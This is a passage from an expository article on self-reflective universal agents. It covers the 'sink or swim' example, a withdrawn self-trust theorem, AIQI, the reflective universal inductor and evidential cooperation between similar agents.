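Predicting its own actions makes the agent cautious about the radioactive room, but the same caution can stop it from carrying out a good plan. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but it may not jump into the water because it could then choose to sink.

Suppose staying is worth 0.4, reaching the other island is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. Reflective AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 0.9. If another agent believes it would swim after jumping with probability only 0.3, it values jumping at 0.27, so it stays. But if it did jump, it would swim, because swimming would be worth 0.9 and drowning 0.

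Experience may never correct this mistake. Suppose ζ contains two policies that always choose the better action on land, but one swims after jumping and the other sinks. As long as the agent stays on land, both policies predict its actions perfectly, so their weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7. This resembles a dogmatic prior, except that the false belief is about the agent's own behavior, and the agent may know the environment perfectly.

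Catt and colleagues' convergence theorem excludes such cases by adding a condition that limits, roughly, how much worse the agent's predicted behavior may be after an action it does not usually take. Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it amounts to knowing that the agent will swim before it has ever jumped.

### Where the self-trust theorem fails

Wyeth tried to replace this condition with a simpler one, that the agent is nearly certain it will follow its own policy. If an agent's self-model exactly matched its policy after every history, the agent would be optimal, because changing a single action after any history would not help it, and with discounted rewards this implies that changing several actions would not help either. According to the theorem in Wyeth's post, which extends this to approximate self-trust, self-reflective AIXI in a deterministic environment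 comes within any chosen ε of the best value if ξ gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the agent follows its own policy in the true environment.

Wyeth later marked this theorem as broken. The proof rewrites the agent's value as a series of maxima over its later actions. This step requires the agent's estimates to be accurate even for actions it never takes, but those estimates may be too low.

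Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent faces the decision only once. It gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows its own policy and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it is broken and will jump and then sink. Let q be the probability that its policy jumps. Self-reflective AIXI treats jumping as evidence, so it values jumping at

(0.99q · 0.9) / (0.99q + 0.01).

| q | Value of jumping | Value of staying | Consistent? |
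|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.4 | No |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.4 | Yes |

If q is 0, jumping would prove to the agent that it is broken, so it stays and gets 0.4 instead of 0.9. Raising the weight of the self-trust hypothesis from 0.99 to 0.999999 doesn't help, because a jump would still rule it out completely. In the full mixture, every finite history has positive probability, so the values of such actions are defined, but they may depend entirely on hypotheses the agent considers extremely unlikely.

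Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated but suggests that cooperative oracles might allow a repair. In the example, such an oracle would select q = 1, and the agent would jump and swim. The post does not give a corrected proof.

### Planning more than one step ahead

An agent can avoid the problem in sink or swim by choosing its next two actions together. But this brings back the problem in the radioactive room, where radiation may change the robot's second action.

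| Actions the agent plans | Radioactive room | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|
| One | Goes to the safe room, worth 0.6 | May stay on the island, worth 0.4 |
| Two | Goes to the hot room, worth 0.5 | Jumps and swims, worth 0.9 |

The agent should distrust its later actions in the first case but not in the second. Wyeth sees an inherent tradeoff, because an agent that plans a sequence of actions must assume it will carry them out.

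*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for every number k, there is a computable environment and a universal prior for which an agent that plans k steps ahead never converges to the best policy according to its own mixture. The construction adapts the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter. It also applies to Self-AIXI, which disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes. According to the paper, Wyeth concurrently indicated that Self-AIXI fails, but without a rigorous proof.

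The paper also proves a positive result for agents whose planning horizon grows without limit as they gain experience. If their mixtures dominate the true world and their calculation errors shrink to 0, their policies become nearly optimal according to their own beliefs, and those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens. The result does not require the condition that Catt and colleagues needed. But such an agent eventually assumes that it will control its actions far into the future, so the result does not replace Wyeth's theorem for agents whose actions the world may corrupt.

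### Learning values without a self-model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts only the total discounted reward over the next H steps if it takes a given action now. It does not predict percepts or its own later actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a fixed probability it acts at random.

The agent only learns the actual total H steps later. A single predictor used at every step would therefore lack the results of its most recent forecasts. To avoid this, AIQI rotates among at least H predictors, so that each receives the result of its last forecast before making the next.

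The totals depend on how the agent acts later, so the correct predictor depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle. Their hypotheses are all the predictors of these totals that an oracle machine can estimate. This class contains the correct predictor if an oracle machine can also estimate the environment. They prove that for any ε > 0, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable. They cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can guarantee this if ε is below 1/4.

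In a repeated version of sink or swim, AIQI would occasionally jump at random and learn that it usually swims. But it might also sink at random. If drowning is permanent, the agent then loses all future reward and still satisfies the guarantee, just as a Thompson sampler can.

Kim and Lee also report using their method to prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal, without the extra condition that Catt and colleagues assume. This result can't hold for every version of Self-AIXI, because a version that always takes the action it values most may stay on the first island forever. The result presumably depends on exploration, as the one for AIQI does.

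### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces an alternative to the reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions only about the universal predictor's forecasts, rather than about every oracle machine. Given a history h, a bit b and a threshold p, it returns whether the predictor gives b a probability above p after h. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The predictor, called a reflective universal inductor, is a mixture of all machines that use this oracle, subject to a limit on their queries.

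| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of its answers | Any oracle machine | One universal mixture |
| Probability lost when a machine never halts | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays missing |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Queries per output bit | Unlimited | The machine must fix a limit before its first query |
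| Planning | Can be exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over a finite number of steps |

The new mixture's main advantage is that it contains no arbitrary predictions from machines that never halt. These machines contribute nothing after they stop producing output, as in Solomonoff's original predictor. The missing probability can represent the possibility that the world, including the agent, stops existing.

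The limit on queries excludes machines that repeat a query until the oracle answers yes. Such a machine's probability of halting jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the oracle's probability of answering yes rises above 0. With a limited number of queries, a machine's output probabilities change continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities. A contrary world for this predictor needs only one query per bit, so the class still contains it.

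The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every universal prior that a computer can approximate from below, including Solomonoff's. It does not settle whether the oracle for a given prior is unique. In every world in the class, the inductor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The class also contains worlds with agents that use the inductor, provided the agents plan a finite number of steps ahead and tolerate some error. They need this tolerance because comparing two actions exactly could require infinitely many queries. The agents can still reduce the error and lengthen their plans over time, so the result about growing horizons applies to them.

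### Cooperation between similar agents

If an agent treats its actions as evidence, it may cooperate with another agent because the two are similar. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which only the current reward counts. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Two identical agents do not know that they are identical. Each gives weight α to the hypothesis that the other follows the same policy as it does, and weight 1 − α to the hypothesis that the two policies were drawn independently from the same prior. Both agents have taken the same actions so far. Let m be the prior probability that a single policy would produce those actions. If the policy is shared, only one policy has to match the history, so the weight of the first hypothesis becomes proportional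 to αm. The second hypothesis requires two independent matches, so its weight becomes proportional to (1 − α)m².

If p is the updated probability of a shared policy, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 more than defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when p is above 1/2. The table shows what happens if α is 0.1 and m halves with each of the first few rounds of mutual defection.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a shared policy | Advantage of cooperating |
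|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Both agents defect for four rounds and then cooperate forever. If the prior gives more weight to policies that always defect, the agents may never start to cooperate. For example, if m never falls below 0.2, they cooperate only if α is above 1/6, so with α = 0.1 they would defect forever.

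The paper argues that α should be large under a prior that favors short programs, because a world with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. It also proves that a Solomonoff prior never treats an agent's policy and its environment as independent, whichever universal machine defines the weights. This makes cooperation between similar agents more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because cooperation depends on how much weight the prior gives to similarity.

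An agent without evidential reasoning can reach the same result through a false belief. If its environment class includes a world in which the opponent's move directly copies its own, it may cooperate because it thinks this will cause the opponent to cooperate. Reflective AIXI's class contains such a world, which resembles the direct hypothesis in Newcomb's problem. The paper objects that a large prior weight is harder to justify for this hypothesis than for the hypothesis that the agents are identical.

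### Unlimited computation

All of these agents have unlimited computing power. Wyeth notes that AIXI has no reason to use a calculator or write down intermediate results, because it can do any calculation itself. A real agent has to decide which calculations are worth doing and when to stop thinking. It also has to act while uncertain about the results of calculations it has not finished.

Calculation can also have physical effects. In a game devised by Nate Soares, a box lets each agent take one of its ten prizes. An agent could get all ten by breaking a code, but the computation would heat up its hardware, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat. Soares argues that AIXI can't represent this problem because it doesn't model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI could learn from experience which calculations produce heat. But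 the formal theory doesn't cover the resources that computation uses, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable.

Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can address limited computation directly. A theory of unlimited agents inside the world also risks being a "theory of nothing", since any agent in a world with limited computing power must be limited too. One could study what happens as both the agent and its world get more computing power, but the result might depend on how fast the agent's power grows relative to the world's.

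Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed more of the boundary by describing the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little about the agent.
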